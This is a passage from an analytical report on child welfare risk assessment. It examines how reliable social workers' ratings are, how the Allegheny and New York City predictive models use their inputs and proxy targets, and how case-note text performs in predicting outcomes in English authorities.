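Past measurements of agreement between raters vary widely. *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of Consensus-Based Risk Assessment* (Barber, Trocmé and colleagues, 2007) summarises several. One test of 63 case files produced a median kappa of 0.66, meaning that the raters achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement on chance agreement. A study of a form used in New Jersey reported agreement coefficients between 0.85 and 0.90.

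The way item ratings are combined into an overall risk level seems to affect how much raters agree. On Ontario's "consensus-based" form, social workers rate 22 items chosen by experts, then use their own judgement to pick the overall level. On an "actuarial" form, a fixed formula sets the level, using items that research has linked to later maltreatment. *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services* (Baird, Wagner and colleagues, 2001) compared the two approaches. As Barber and colleagues describe the study, trained readers assessed 80 anonymised files, and each file received four independent ratings. The readers disagreed a good deal on all three forms tested, but significantly less on the actuarial one. This is to be expected, since a formula removes one step where people can differ, though it does not make the items themselves any more accurate.

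In a Dutch study, Vial and colleagues asked 63 professionals and 65 master's students to rate four cases each, drawn from a set of 24 based on real families. The raters used a form called the ARIJ, which turns their answers into a risk level by a fixed formula. They agreed only moderately on the individual risk items but almost perfectly on the final level. Differences on single items may cancel out in the total, or be too small to change the level. Two social workers can therefore give a family the same risk level for different reasons, and someone who sees only the level will not see the difference. In earlier research that Vial and colleagues cite, people agreed more about concrete items, such as a child's age, than about whether a child was adequately supervised.

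Kirk and Martens had 55 social workers in three American states and Australia use the North Carolina scale to rate a fictional Alaska Native family before and after it received services. Kirk reports that 70% to 90% of them came within one point of the group's average, and calls this "very good alignment". Allowing a one-point difference is generous on a six-point scale. If the average is -1, a worker who chose 0 and one who chose -2 both count as aligned, although the first found no reason for public intervention and the second found a moderate problem.

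The people who ran these last two studies had an interest in the results. Three of the four Dutch researchers developed the ARIJ, and Kirk's co-author directs the organisation that sells the North Carolina scale. A more general limitation is that everyone in such a study reads the same text. Two social workers who visited the same house on different days would talk to the family differently, look into different rooms and come away with different information, so agreement is probably lower in practice than in such studies.

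### Mistakes that social workers share

Even if social workers agreed closely, their ratings could still be wrong. A rating can be thought of as the sum of three things: the level the family's situation warrants, an error that all social workers tend to make, and an error specific to the social worker who filled in the form. Suppose a family warrants -1, but social workers in general rate such families a point too harshly, and individual ratings vary around -2 with a standard deviation of one point. The average of 25 independent ratings would have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so it would almost certainly fall close to -2. Averaging more ratings would further reduce the effect of individual errors but leave the shared error unchanged.

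A predictive risk model learns from thousands of ratings, so the quirks of individual social workers will partly cancel out. A prejudice common to the whole workforce will remain, and the model may treat it as a fact about families. But for a family that has met only one social worker, that worker's quirks matter as much as the shared prejudice.

The agreement studies do little to reveal errors that all raters share. Kirk and Martens tested whether the social workers' race, sex, age, education, experience or location affected their ratings. Only 8 of 120 tests were statistically significant, and about six would be expected by chance if those characteristics made no difference. This is some evidence that the groups rated the case alike, though the study used only one invented family and volunteers who were already familiar with the scale. But the tests would have given the same results if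 all the workers had rated the family too harshly.

Social workers' judgements are likely to share errors. Kirkman and Melrose (2014), in *Clinical Judgement and Decision-Making in Children's Social Work*, describe social workers' tendencies to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, give too much weight to events that come easily to mind, and judge a case by comparison with others instead of on its own merits. Their report draws on seven days of visits to five English councils and on research into decision-making, so it does not show how often these tendencies change a decision. But the tendencies are common among people in general, and there is no reason to think the errors would cancel out.

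The wording of a form can also introduce errors. Some social workers Williams interviewed thought the North Carolina criteria wrongly treated living on state benefits, not belonging to a religious group and being born with a disability as problems. The 2022 edition still lists tattoos and "outlandish dress" among possible signs of a serious challenge in a teenager's behaviour. Social workers who follow such wording carefully will agree with one another more, but the ratings they agree on may be wrong.

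There is also no settled standard for checking the ratings. *Which factors in a child welfare worker's environment influence their decision making* (Gibbs, 2025) describes working definitions of neglect as "somewhat subjective". *A systematic review of measures of child neglect* (Haworth, 2022) reports that a search of ten databases found only two measures that met the inclusion criteria, and neither covered neglect completely.

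### When a rating sets a payment

Ratings can stop being honest attempts to describe a family when money depends on them. At a child welfare agency in a large Midwestern city, social workers filled in a form called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) for every foster child, to assess the child's mental health and plan suitable help. The state then decided to use it to set foster parents' pay as well, with higher payments for children with greater needs. Once a social worker had entered the scores, the software calculated the payment. Of 20 staff interviewed there in 2019 and 2020, 17 readily recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

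When foster parents thought the payment was too low, social workers raised the child's scores until the software produced a higher one. They did this because a foster parent who feels underpaid may give the child up, and moving from home to home harms children. New social workers learned from experienced ones how to get the result they wanted. Social workers had to fill in the form again every six months, so foster parents who took a child to therapy and helped the child to calm down could see their pay fall as the child improved. Because of high caseloads, staff often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a motive to exaggerate, and not to teachers or others who knew the child.

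The interviews come from a single agency and do not show how many scores social workers changed, or by how much, but the direction of the error is clear. Children whose foster parents complained would look more troubled on paper than they were, and children who recovered would seem to have made no progress. If a developer later used CANS scores to predict which children needed help, the predictions would partly reflect which foster parents had argued about money. Social workers share this bias for a practical reason, and more training in filling in the form would not remove it.

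The same agency had another form, on which a whole team scored a child and the child's carers on seven trauma-related matters. No payment depended on the scores, and managers refused to combine them into a single figure because they believed staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number. Most interviewees liked this form much better and said it helped them discuss what to do next. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) uses the term "repair work" for the extra labour that social workers take on when software disrupts their decisions. One example might be raising a score to save a foster placement, which fixes the problem for one child but leaves a false entry in the record.

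### Points and budgets in English adult care

Some English councils use a points-based form to work out how much support a disabled or elderly person is likely to need. They convert the total into an "indicative budget", a first estimate of what the person's care will cost.

An invented example shows how much can depend on one answer. A woman with arthritis gets 12 points for needing help with washing and dressing every day, 6 for some help with meals, 8 for being at risk of falls at night and 14 for being unable to go out alone. At £8 a week per point, her 40 points give £320, and the council takes off a quarter because her sister helps. Her indicative budget is £240 a week. Suppose the social worker instead decides that she needs help with washing and dressing "several times a week", perhaps because she manages by herself on good days and played down the bad ones. That answer is worth 7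 points, so her total falls to 35 and her budget to £210 a week, which is £1,560 less over a year.

The council could make the same cut without changing any answer in the assessment. If it reduced the value of a point from £8 to £7, her 40 points would again produce £210, even though her needs were the same. Someone who knows only the final sum can't tell whether the social worker has misunderstood her or the council has less money, so it matters whether people can see the weights.

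English courts have allowed such schemes, but only as a starting point. In a 2010 case about Kensington and Chelsea, the Court of Appeal accepted that a council could use points to reach a first figure, but held that it had to explain how the money would meet the person's needs. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against a severely disabled man who had challenged Cambridgeshire's offer of £84,678 a year, but said that a council must cost the services a person needs in reasonable detail, to check whether the first figure is too high or too low. Both cases predate the Care Act 2014, which now governs adult care in England. The statutory guidance to that Act warns that complex allocation schemes may not work for people with multiple complex needs.

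Under the judgments, the safeguard is the second step, in which someone compares the sum with the actual cost of care. That step takes time, and a busy social worker may be inclined to accept the sum as it is, or to adjust an answer until the sum looks right. CANS creates much the same incentive.

### The case for structure

Despite these faults, a form makes it easier for other people to see judgements that a social worker would make anyway. The NSPCC's use of the North Carolina scale best shows what structure can add. In each case of suspected neglect, one of the charity's social workers and one from the council visited the family together, scored it separately and compared their scores. If the scores differed by two points or more, the two workers' managers met to settle the difference. If the workers had written narratives instead, they might have disagreed just as much without anyone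 noticing.

Several of the people Williams interviewed said that having to cover every item helped them notice things they would otherwise have missed. One social worker noticed a girl wearing plimsolls to school in winter, one of the "tiny points" that get lost among bigger worries. Another spent twenty minutes on a family's finances, which she would never normally have done, and discovered that a lot of money was coming in but little was being spent on the children. Some workers also found strengths in families they had come to see only as a collection of problems.

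The fixed zero helped counter the habit of judging by comparison. When a council social worker kept saying that a family was doing much better than six months earlier, her NSPCC colleague replied that a family that had gone from -3 to -2 was still not doing well enough. Improvement from a terrible start can look like success in a narrative, and children can stay in neglectful homes as a result.

The evidence for these benefits is modest. The charity evaluated its own service, spoke to no parents or children and did not test whether children did better. It received only 70 of a possible 514 survey responses. Of these, 51% reported that the social worker's understanding of the family had improved and 46% reported no change. The social workers also spent more time with families than usual and had a second person to challenge them, and either might have helped as much as the scale. Staff thought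 the quality of the evidence suffered when there was no time for the joint scoring meeting.

Social workers who had made up their minds could also ignore the scale. One had already decided to close a case and told her NSPCC colleague that there was no point in coming on the second round of visits. Others left the report out of meetings when it did not support what they wanted to do. In those cases, though, other people could at least ask to see the scores. One NSPCC worker went directly to the council's reviewing officer and asked for the report to be considered.

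## How a record becomes a risk score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates its score from records that jails, clinics, maternity wards and child welfare staff had made for other purposes. It uses no ratings like those on the North Carolina scale, and the county's hotline had no assessment form before 2016. Social workers' judgements affect the score mostly through their past decisions, such as a finding that an allegation was true.

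The tool covers only some calls. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect. For less serious reports, call screeners, who answer the phones, and their supervisors decide whether to "screen in" a family for investigation or screen it out. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reported more than 80 decisions a day.

In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. Brodsky's *Recognize* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Safe and Stable Futures, presents predictive risk models as a way to modernise child protection, and the group's slides name Allegheny as a leading jurisdiction. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining the tool for possible civil rights violations, according to The Markup's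 *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025).

### From 451 variables to one number

The county had moved to a third version of the tool by 2023, but the developers published a full list of inputs for the second, introduced in December 2018. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) began with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one call. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated and assembled 451 variables for each, covering the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other people named in the call. They used these to predict whether the child would enter foster care or another placement outside the home within two years. For every child who did, between four and five did not.

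The developers fitted the model to 70% of these records and tested it on the rest. For the first version, they had split some siblings between the two groups. A model tested on the sibling of a child in its training data will look more accurate than it would with a new family, so this time they put all the children from the same call in the same group.

The model is a weighted sum. If p is the probability of removal and x1, x2 and so on are the inputs, then

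log(p / (1 - p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...

The fitting procedure chooses each weight b. Suppose a child starts at -2.2 on this scale, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. If two recent calls about the child add 0.5 and a parent's recent spell in jail adds 0.4, the total is -1.3, which corresponds to 21%. These weights are invented, but the county will supply the real ones on request. The developers used a method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, and 126 of the 451 variables kept a nonzero weight. Two more complex methods predicted about equally well, but faults in them would have been harder to trace.

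The developers measured the model's accuracy by how often it would rank a randomly chosen child who was later removed above a randomly chosen child who was not. It did so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The software then ranks the probability on a scale from 1 to 20. A child gets 20 if the predicted probability would fall in the top 5% of those in the development data. In the test data, about 55% of children with a score of 20 left home within two years.

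The screener sees one result for the whole call, based on the highest score among the children on it, rather than a score for each child. If the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and selects no investigation. In all other cases the screener sees the number. Supervisors can override either default. Investigators never see the score.

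Giving a household the score of its highest-scoring child has a large effect. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, used the county's data and the model's weights. It gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. Even if the call was about the five-year-old, the screener would see only that the family was high-risk. When the researchers applied the current rule to the development data, it labelled 33% of households with a Black member high-risk, against 20% of other households, and household size did not explain the gap.

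### What the inputs record

Some of the 126 inputs are events or plain facts, such as the child's age, the mother's age when the child was born and the number of earlier births. One records whether the call came in the morning. An input can receive a weight even if it does not cause harm or have any obvious connection with it.

Many of the other inputs depend on somebody's judgement. Fourteen record the type of allegation in the current call, such as neglect, truancy, an inadequate home or "imminent risk", and somebody had to fit what the caller said into these categories. The model also counts earlier allegations that an investigator found to be true, earlier decisions to open a case, and earlier stays in foster care. The label "alleged victim" is also a judgement. The county's documentation for the first version of the model called it "somewhat arbitrary" because staff have to assess every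 child on a call.

Many inputs mainly record contact with public services. They include whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth, whether a parent has used the county's mental health or addiction services, and whether the county's systems already held an identity number for the child. They also include the number of earlier calls about the child. Anyone can make a call, and it counts whether or not the report was true. A parent's visits to a private therapist probably don't appear in this data. When a record is missing, the model sets the input to zero. Many groups of inputs have a separate marker for missing data, but no marker shows treatment that the county never knew about.

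Twenty-five inputs come from jail and juvenile probation records, and these are harder to classify. A month in jail is an event, but it also reflects where police patrol and whom they arrest. The input counts the month even if the person was never convicted.

The ACLU researchers found people in the data whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with the county's behavioural health services. That history raised the score by between zero and three points. A score of 18 triggers a default investigation, so three points can be enough to trigger one.

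The model's inputs also depend on how agencies keep their records. The developers dropped public benefits records from the second version because the data had changed and no longer matched what they had used before. They also dropped most of the mental health inputs because agencies had changed how they classified diagnoses, but the third version includes diagnoses again. A family's score could therefore change between versions even if nothing about the family had changed.

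The meaning of a simple count, such as the number of earlier calls about a child, can change when reporting rules change. On 31 December 2014, Pennsylvania widened the range of people who must report suspected abuse. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), this change made the training data inconsistent. The second version was developed entirely on calls from before that date but scored only later ones. Three earlier calls about a child may therefore have meant something different in 2019 than in 2012.

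### When missing information matters

None of the 126 inputs describes how a caller sounded, or what a social worker noticed on an earlier visit unless it led to a recorded decision. Whether these omissions make the score worse is partly a mathematical question.

Let X be everything recorded about a case and U everything relevant that nobody recorded. Let Y be 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not. The best possible score from the record alone is P(Y=1|X), the proportion of all cases with that record in which harm follows. "Best" here means that it has the smallest expected squared error, the average of the squared gap between score and outcome. No software can beat it using the same X. Someone who also knew U could use P(Y=1|X,U), and would reduce the expected squared error by

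E[(Y - P(Y=1|X))²] - E[(Y - P(Y=1|X,U))²] = E[Var(P(Y=1|X,U) | X)]

The right-hand side is the loss from not recording U. It is the variance in true risk among cases that share the same record, averaged over all records. If the cases with a given record all carry the same risk, nothing is lost. So unrecorded information matters to the score only if it helps predict the outcome beyond what the record already predicts. For example, a foul smell in a house may be a real sign of neglect, but leaving it out loses little if almost every such house belongs to a family with a string of earlier calls, and families with that string carry much the same risk with or without the smell.

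Suppose 1,000 calls have identical records, but in 200 of them the child had seemed frightened. Harm follows in 80 of those 200 cases (40%) and in 40 of the other 800 (5%). Because the records are identical, the model gives every call the same score of 12%, which is the average rate across all 1,000. That score is too low for the frightened children and more than double the actual rate for the rest.

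Suppose the agency then adds a tick-box for fear. Social workers tick it for 60% of the frightened children and 10% of the others, which makes 120 correct ticks and 80 wrong ones. Harm follows in 52 of the 200 ticked cases, so they score 26%, while the unticked cases score 8.5%.

| What the model knows | Scores | Expected squared error | Harmed children found by investigating the 200 highest scores |
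|---|---|---|---|
| The record only | 12% for everyone | 0.1056 | 24 (chosen at random) |
| The record and the tick-box | 26% or 8.5% | 0.1007 | 52 |
| The record and who was really frightened | 40% or 5% | 0.0860 | 80 |

Perfect knowledge of the children's fear would cut the error by 0.0196. The tick-box cuts it by 0.0049, a quarter as much. The correlation between ticks and real fear in this example is 0.5, and the share of the gain recovered is the square of that correlation, so moderate recording errors lose most of the benefit. The box does better when measured by the number of harmed children found, which it raises from 24 to 52, half the possible improvement. The example assumes that the social workers' mistakes are unrelated to how much danger a child is in. If the children at greatest risk were also the best at hiding their fear, the box would recover less.

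A loss of accuracy does not always change what happens to a family. If an agency investigated every call with a score above 4%, it would investigate all 1,000 with or without the information about fear. If it investigated only calls above 20%, which ones it investigated would depend entirely on that information. The consequences of a mistake also matter. Allegheny has a second model, Hello Baby, which identifies families with newborns who might benefit from extra help, and *AI Mismatches* argues that moderate accuracy is enough for that purpose.

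The ACLU audit tested the same principle on recorded data. When the researchers retrained the model without juvenile probation records, the developers' accuracy measure fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, because other inputs already supplied nearly all the same information. Yet among families with a juvenile probation history, the share labelled high-risk would have fallen by more than 10%. An item can therefore add almost nothing to average accuracy and still substantially affect how the families it concerns are labelled.

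Nobody can run that test on information that was never recorded. A researcher would first have to get screeners to write down their impressions of a sample of calls, and then follow the children. At the hotline, the most obvious candidate for U is the call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the county's screeners as having both the caller's account and the administrative data. The second version of the model has the allegation's category but not the caller's account.

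### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The worked example assumed that somebody finds out whether harm followed. Often nobody does, so developers use proxies. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: another referral and a stay in foster care within two years.

The first Allegheny version used two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted whether somebody would report a child again after the county had screened out the first call. The screener saw whichever score was higher. The developers dropped the second model partly because it could give high scores to children in custody disputes, where the same complaint comes in repeatedly. Black children are also most over-represented at the hotline stage, so a model that predicts future calls tends to give them higher scores.

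Removal is a more serious event than a telephone call, but it still depends on officials as well as parents. If R is removal and H is harm, then

P(R=1|X) = P(R=1|H=1,X) × P(H=1|X) + P(R=1|H=0,X) × P(H=0|X)

The model estimates the left-hand side, but a screener would want to know P(H=1|X), the chance of harm. The two remaining terms, P(R=1|H=1,X) and P(R=1|H=0,X), describe how often officials remove children who have been harmed and how often they remove children who have not.

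Suppose harm occurs in 10% of investigated families in each of two neighbourhoods, and the agency removes 80% of the harmed children in both. It also removes 5% of the unharmed children in the first neighbourhood and 15% in the second, where social workers are quicker to see danger in a crowded flat. The removal rates are then 12.5% and 21.5%. A model that used the neighbourhood as an input would give higher scores in the second, and two years later the removals would appear to confirm those scores. Testing the model on more removals would not reveal the problem. The second Allegheny version uses poverty rates, though it does not use neighbourhoods by name.

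The choice of target also affects what counts as lost information. If social workers remove children partly because a home is cluttered, clutter predicts removal, and a model with no record of clutter will predict removal less well. If clutter has no connection with harm, that loss of accuracy doesn't matter. When removal is the target, a social worker's prejudice could be mistaken for valuable information missing from the record.

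The county has described the score in different ways. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) says that the tool predicts foster care placement. The 2024 review refers to safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal. The 2026 web page says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Unless the county has changed the target since 2024, the newest wording mentions harm but omits removal, the proxy for harm that the tool predicts, so a parent or new screener who read only that page would misunderstand the score.

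Past judgements can also affect later scores. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to a removal, and removals may become training data for a later version of the tool. The ACLU researchers call this a feedback loop and doubt that anyone can say when such a tool has made an error. The county's rule that investigators never see the score weakens the loop, because they reach their conclusions without it, but the score still influences which families they investigate. Each new call or opened case may also be used to score the family the next time someone reports them.

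### Calls that nobody investigated

The developers left 36,410 of the 82,211 records, or 44%, out of training because the county had screened those calls out. They had good reason to be wary of these records, because the county is unlikely to remove a child from a family it has never investigated, so the absence of a removal is weak evidence that the child was safe. If they had included the records, the training data would have counted every unnoticed case of harm among them as a good outcome.

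Leaving out the screened-out calls causes a different problem, because the model then learns only from calls that past screeners thought worth investigating but scores every new call. In the example of the 1,000 calls, suppose that 200 callers mentioned the child's fear, and that screeners investigated all of those calls and 200 of the other 800. Harm follows in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, or 90 of the 400 investigated cases. A model trained on those 400 would give all calls with this record a score of 22.5%, although the true rate among the 1,000 is 12%. The score is too high because the screeners chose which calls to investigate using information that the model does not have. The size of this error in Allegheny is unknown, because nobody recorded what happened to most of the children whose calls were screened out.

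*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) raises the further difficulty that the decision to investigate can change the outcome. A social worker may prevent a removal by finding the family childcare, or start one after discovering drugs within a toddler's reach. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the Allegheny model as estimating the probability that an investigation will end in placement. A screener also needs to know what will happen to the child if nobody investigates. A family that would do badly without a little help, but well with it, could get a low score because similar families were investigated and helped in the past.

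### Hospital records as an outside check

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes the main objection to the AFST: "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" The tool's developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, accept that there are "valid concerns" that such models predict the response of institutions instead of the underlying risk to children.

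According to the county's 2024 review, before the tool was introduced, nearly half of the calls with the lowest risk led to an investigation, while screeners turned away a quarter of those with the highest. The risk levels in that comparison come from the tool, so the figures show only that screeners' decisions often differed from the model's scores. Concluding that the screeners were wrong requires already believing that the score tracks harm.

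The developers' better answer uses data from outside the child welfare system. They linked the county's referrals to records from the Pittsburgh children's hospital that most children in the county use. They then compared the odds of a later hospital visit for children on high-risk calls with the odds for children on other calls. They included cancer as a "placebo" because a score that measures the risk of maltreatment should be unrelated to cancer.

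| Hospital visit after the call | Odds ratio, all children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Across all children, the odds of a later visit for an abusive injury were 46% higher after a high-risk call (odds ratio 1.46, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.59), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developers also looked at deaths and near-deaths serious enough for a formal review under state law. Each extra point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more such cases per 1,000 children. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale would be about 1.4 per 1,000, a small increase in a grave outcome. These results are hard to explain if the score reflects only the habits of officials.

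The placebo result is less reassuring than the developers suggest. They report no strong correlation between cancer and the score, and conclude that the tool picks out only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. That holds for all children together and for Black children, since both intervals for cancer include 1. For non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68, with an interval from 1.16 to 2.43, which is slightly higher than the same group's odds ratio for abusive injury. Since child abuse does not cause cancer, perhaps non-Black children with high scores were more likely to use this hospital, for any condition, than those with lower scores. If so, hospital use also explains some of the link with injuries. Cancer in children is rare, so the result may also be due to chance, but a placebo test that fails in one of two groups should lower confidence in the other results for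 non-Black children.

The link with injuries is also weaker for Black children in every row. Their high scores may result more from how agencies have treated Black families and less from danger at home, or the hospital records may be less complete for some families than for others. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

"Any injury" is also a broad category. It includes road accidents, falls, reactions to animals and plants, and complications of medical treatment. Poor supervision may contribute to some of these, but many happen to well-supervised children. Much neglect never brings a child to hospital, though neglect is a large part of what the tool screens for. A child who is often hungry or left alone could be in serious trouble without appearing in the table.

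Moon and colleagues object that child welfare staff would probably intervene once they considered a family high-risk, which could distort a comparison of scores with later hospital visits. Effective help would prevent injuries and make the score look worse than it is, while a social worker who insisted that a doctor examine every bruise would increase hospital visits and make it look better. On balance, the hospital comparison supports the modest claim that children with high scores are on average more likely to get hurt, but it does not show that ranking children by their chance of removal also ranks them by danger.

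### New York City's model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) chose a different target for its model, which estimates the chance that a child will suffer severe harm. An internal team developed the model, and the agency launched it in 2018. According to an article from the Social Science Research Council, another ACS model, for repeat maltreatment in families receiving preventive services, dates from 2017. The Markup obtained an internal audit of the severe-harm model through a public records request and reported on it in May 2025.

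The model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Its inputs include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a carer's physical and mental health, and past involvement with the agency. They also include the number of calls about the child and the length of each call in minutes, which may roughly reflect how much the caller had to say. ACS uses the scores to pick 200 or 300 cases a month for extra review, after which a senior specialist may direct investigators to interview more people or consult lawyers and clinicians. ACS does not use the model at its hotline.

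Severe harm is much closer than removal to what the agency wants to prevent, and it depends less on the agency's own decisions. The model scores families already under investigation, so the lack of outcome data for screened-out calls should also matter less. But someone still has to notice the harm and attribute it to the family, and The Markup reports that Black families can face closer scrutiny than white families over similar injuries. The agency acknowledges in its audit that the training data probably contain "some implicit and systemic biases".

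Predicting a rarer outcome also produces more false alarms. If 5 in every 1,000 investigations ended in severe harm, and the model found a group of families at ten times that risk, 95% of the families in the group would still not severely harm a child. The audit describes the model's predictions about hundreds of cases as "more likely to be incorrect than correct". It also found that the model identified past cases of harm more accurately than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one year old or a carer had misused drugs.

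An Allegheny screener knows that a score exists and can compare it with what the caller said, but ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model has flagged a case. A caseworker who has been inside the home therefore has no particular reason to mention facts missing from the model's data unless the senior specialist asks. ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes outcomes for families, including whether more children are removed, and its spokesperson said an experiment was not feasible. Severe harm may well be too rare for a trial to measure, but removals are easier to count, and researchers have already run a randomised trial of a hotline model in Larimer County, Colorado.

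## How well records predict, with and without case notes

Researchers cannot test a model on information that nobody wrote down, but they can test whether case notes improve its predictions. Agencies already hold these notes, which contain some information that forms have no field for, but many predictive risk models ignore them. A researcher can build one model from ratings, dates and past decisions, build another that also uses the notes, and compare their predictions. If the notes help a lot, they contain predictive information that the forms leave out. A small improvement is harder to explain, because the notes may omit the same things as the forms, the software may process them badly, or the extra detail may be unrelated to what happens next.

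### What a 95% success rate can mean

In May 2019, Somerset council published papers about an algorithm that the Behavioural Insights Team had developed to help social workers spot cases likely to come back. The council wrote that early work indicated "a success rate of 95%", but did not explain what it counted as a success. Community Care reported that the team had tried the system on real data but that social workers had not yet used it.

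Suppose an agency closes 1,000 cases and 50 of them (5%) later come back. Software that predicts that no case will come back is right about the other 950. Its accuracy, the share of all its predictions that are right, is 95%, but it identifies none of the children whose cases came back.

Now suppose a model flags 60 of the 1,000 cases, and 30 of those come back. The model is right about those 30 and about 920 of the cases it did not flag, so its accuracy is also 95%. Precision and recall show how it differs from software that always answers "no":

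precision = flagged cases that come back / all flagged cases = 30/60 = 50%

recall = flagged cases that come back / all cases that come back = 30/50 = 60%

An agency can raise recall by flagging more families, but precision will usually fall, so neither figure means much without the other.

Allegheny's developers used a ranking measure, usually called the area under the curve (AUC), that does not depend on how many cases an agency flags. Their model scored 0.76, while guessing scores 0.5. AUC can make a model look better than it is when the event is rare. In the Somerset-style example, a returning case that outranks 90% of the cases that stay closed still ranks below 95 of them. Average precision, a stricter measure, is the mean of the precision at each point in the ranked list where a returning case appears. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of cases that return, 0.05 in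 this example.

*Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of predictive analytics in children's social care and found that most models came with limited information about their development or error rates. Few studies examined how false alarms affect families.

### Words that go with further action

The Behavioural Insights Team had first asked whether English records contained patterns strong enough to predict anything. In *Decision-Making in Children's Social Care*, Tupper, Broad and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of about 49,000 children referred to three authorities between July 2010 and June 2014. They looked at which recorded facts were associated with a referral proceeding to further action, and which were associated with it later becoming a serious case.

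In all three authorities, referrals that arrived at a weekend or by email were less likely to go further. But other patterns reversed between authorities. When teams had more cases, two authorities took a smaller share of referrals forward and the third took a larger share. A model trained in one authority could therefore predict poorly in another, even if both kept perfect records.

One finding suggests that a model might sometimes correct social workers' decisions. In the only authority with the relevant data, children whose parents had a recorded history of domestic violence, alcoholism or drug use were 8 percentage points less likely to have a referral taken forward, although their cases were more likely to become serious. Tupper and colleagues wonder whether social workers had come to see such families' troubles as normal, or whether other agencies were already helping.

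A different authority supplied text from a box in which its social workers described the background to a referral, what they had observed and why they favoured a course of action. The researchers counted words from prepared lists of harms and protective factors. After they allowed for the length of the entry, further action was 1% more likely for each extra harm word, while protective words made no difference. Length mattered more, with further action 10% more likely for every additional 100 words.

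Individual words were a poor guide to whether a referral led to further action. "Smack", "evict" and "groomed" were associated with further action, but "smacking", "evicted" and "grooming" were associated with none. "Love" was associated with further action, apparently because social workers acknowledged a parent's love before describing the problem. Some estimates cannot be taken literally. In one, a mention of "SDM", a structured decision-making form, made a referral 154 percentage points more likely to go no further, which is impossible because a probability cannot change by more than 100 points.

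A deeper problem with using this text to predict further action is that social workers wrote it to explain their decision, then selected the outcome and sent the entry to a manager. Someone who has decided to investigate will write more about bruises and less about accidents. The text may therefore predict the decision well without containing any information about the child that would help someone else make it.

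Tupper and colleagues concluded that a predictive tool "may not be possible" with the data they had. Authorities kept much of the important information in free text, and so many factors predicted outcomes that most cases probably had their own combination. The team still expected better data to make prediction possible. Their report seems to be the one that Wassall and colleagues date to 2016.

### Closed cases that came back

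The Behavioural Insights Team's *Using Data Science in Policy* describes the team's next attempt, in 2017, with one authority that had received 11,000 children's cases over two years and closed 5,117 of them immediately. Of the closed cases, 1,693 later came back, and 583 of those led to something serious, such as an enquiry into whether a child was at risk of significant harm. The developers tried to predict the 583 from what the authority knew when it closed the case. This was a better target than the earlier one because the serious events happened after the social worker had written the notes, so the notes could not simply be an explanation of them.

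The developers used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together and measures how much of each document belongs to each group. They combined these topics and some word counts with structured data, including the child's age, school attendance and referral source. The resulting model flagged just under 6% of the closed cases, and these included 45.6% of the cases that came back and became serious. The team reported false positives at 0.6%.

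For every 1,000 closed cases, those figures mean about 114 would return and become serious. The model would flag about 58 cases, 52 correctly and six wrongly, and miss 62. Precision would be about 90% and recall about 46%. Accuracy would be about 93%, close to Somerset's figure, but software that always answered "no" would be 89% accurate.

These results are striking, but they come from a single authority and from the organisation that was turning the model into a product. It is also unclear how much the notes improved prediction, because the team's summary attributes the 45.6% to text alone, while the main account attributes it to text and structured data together.

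The most useful topic restored something that the forms had lost. It appeared in notes where the social worker carefully justified closing the case, often because the evidence was thin or the family had refused help. One practitioner told the team that staff sometimes had a gut feeling that "this will come back because we haven't effectively changed the dynamics". Forms have no field for such a feeling, and a careful social worker might not state it in a note either, but it seems to have affected how they wrote, and the software could detect that.

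A signal like this may not last. The team planned a tool that would rate a case red, amber or green when a social worker pasted in the notes, and show the phrases that contributed most to the rating. Anyone who used it for a few weeks could learn which phrases turned a case red. A new manager could also remove the signal by accident by asking for shorter explanations.

The developers said they missed cases because some families hide problems or pretend to cooperate out of fear of social workers, and because staff have little time to find evidence. Using software to read the notes cannot overcome either difficulty.

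### A larger test in four authorities

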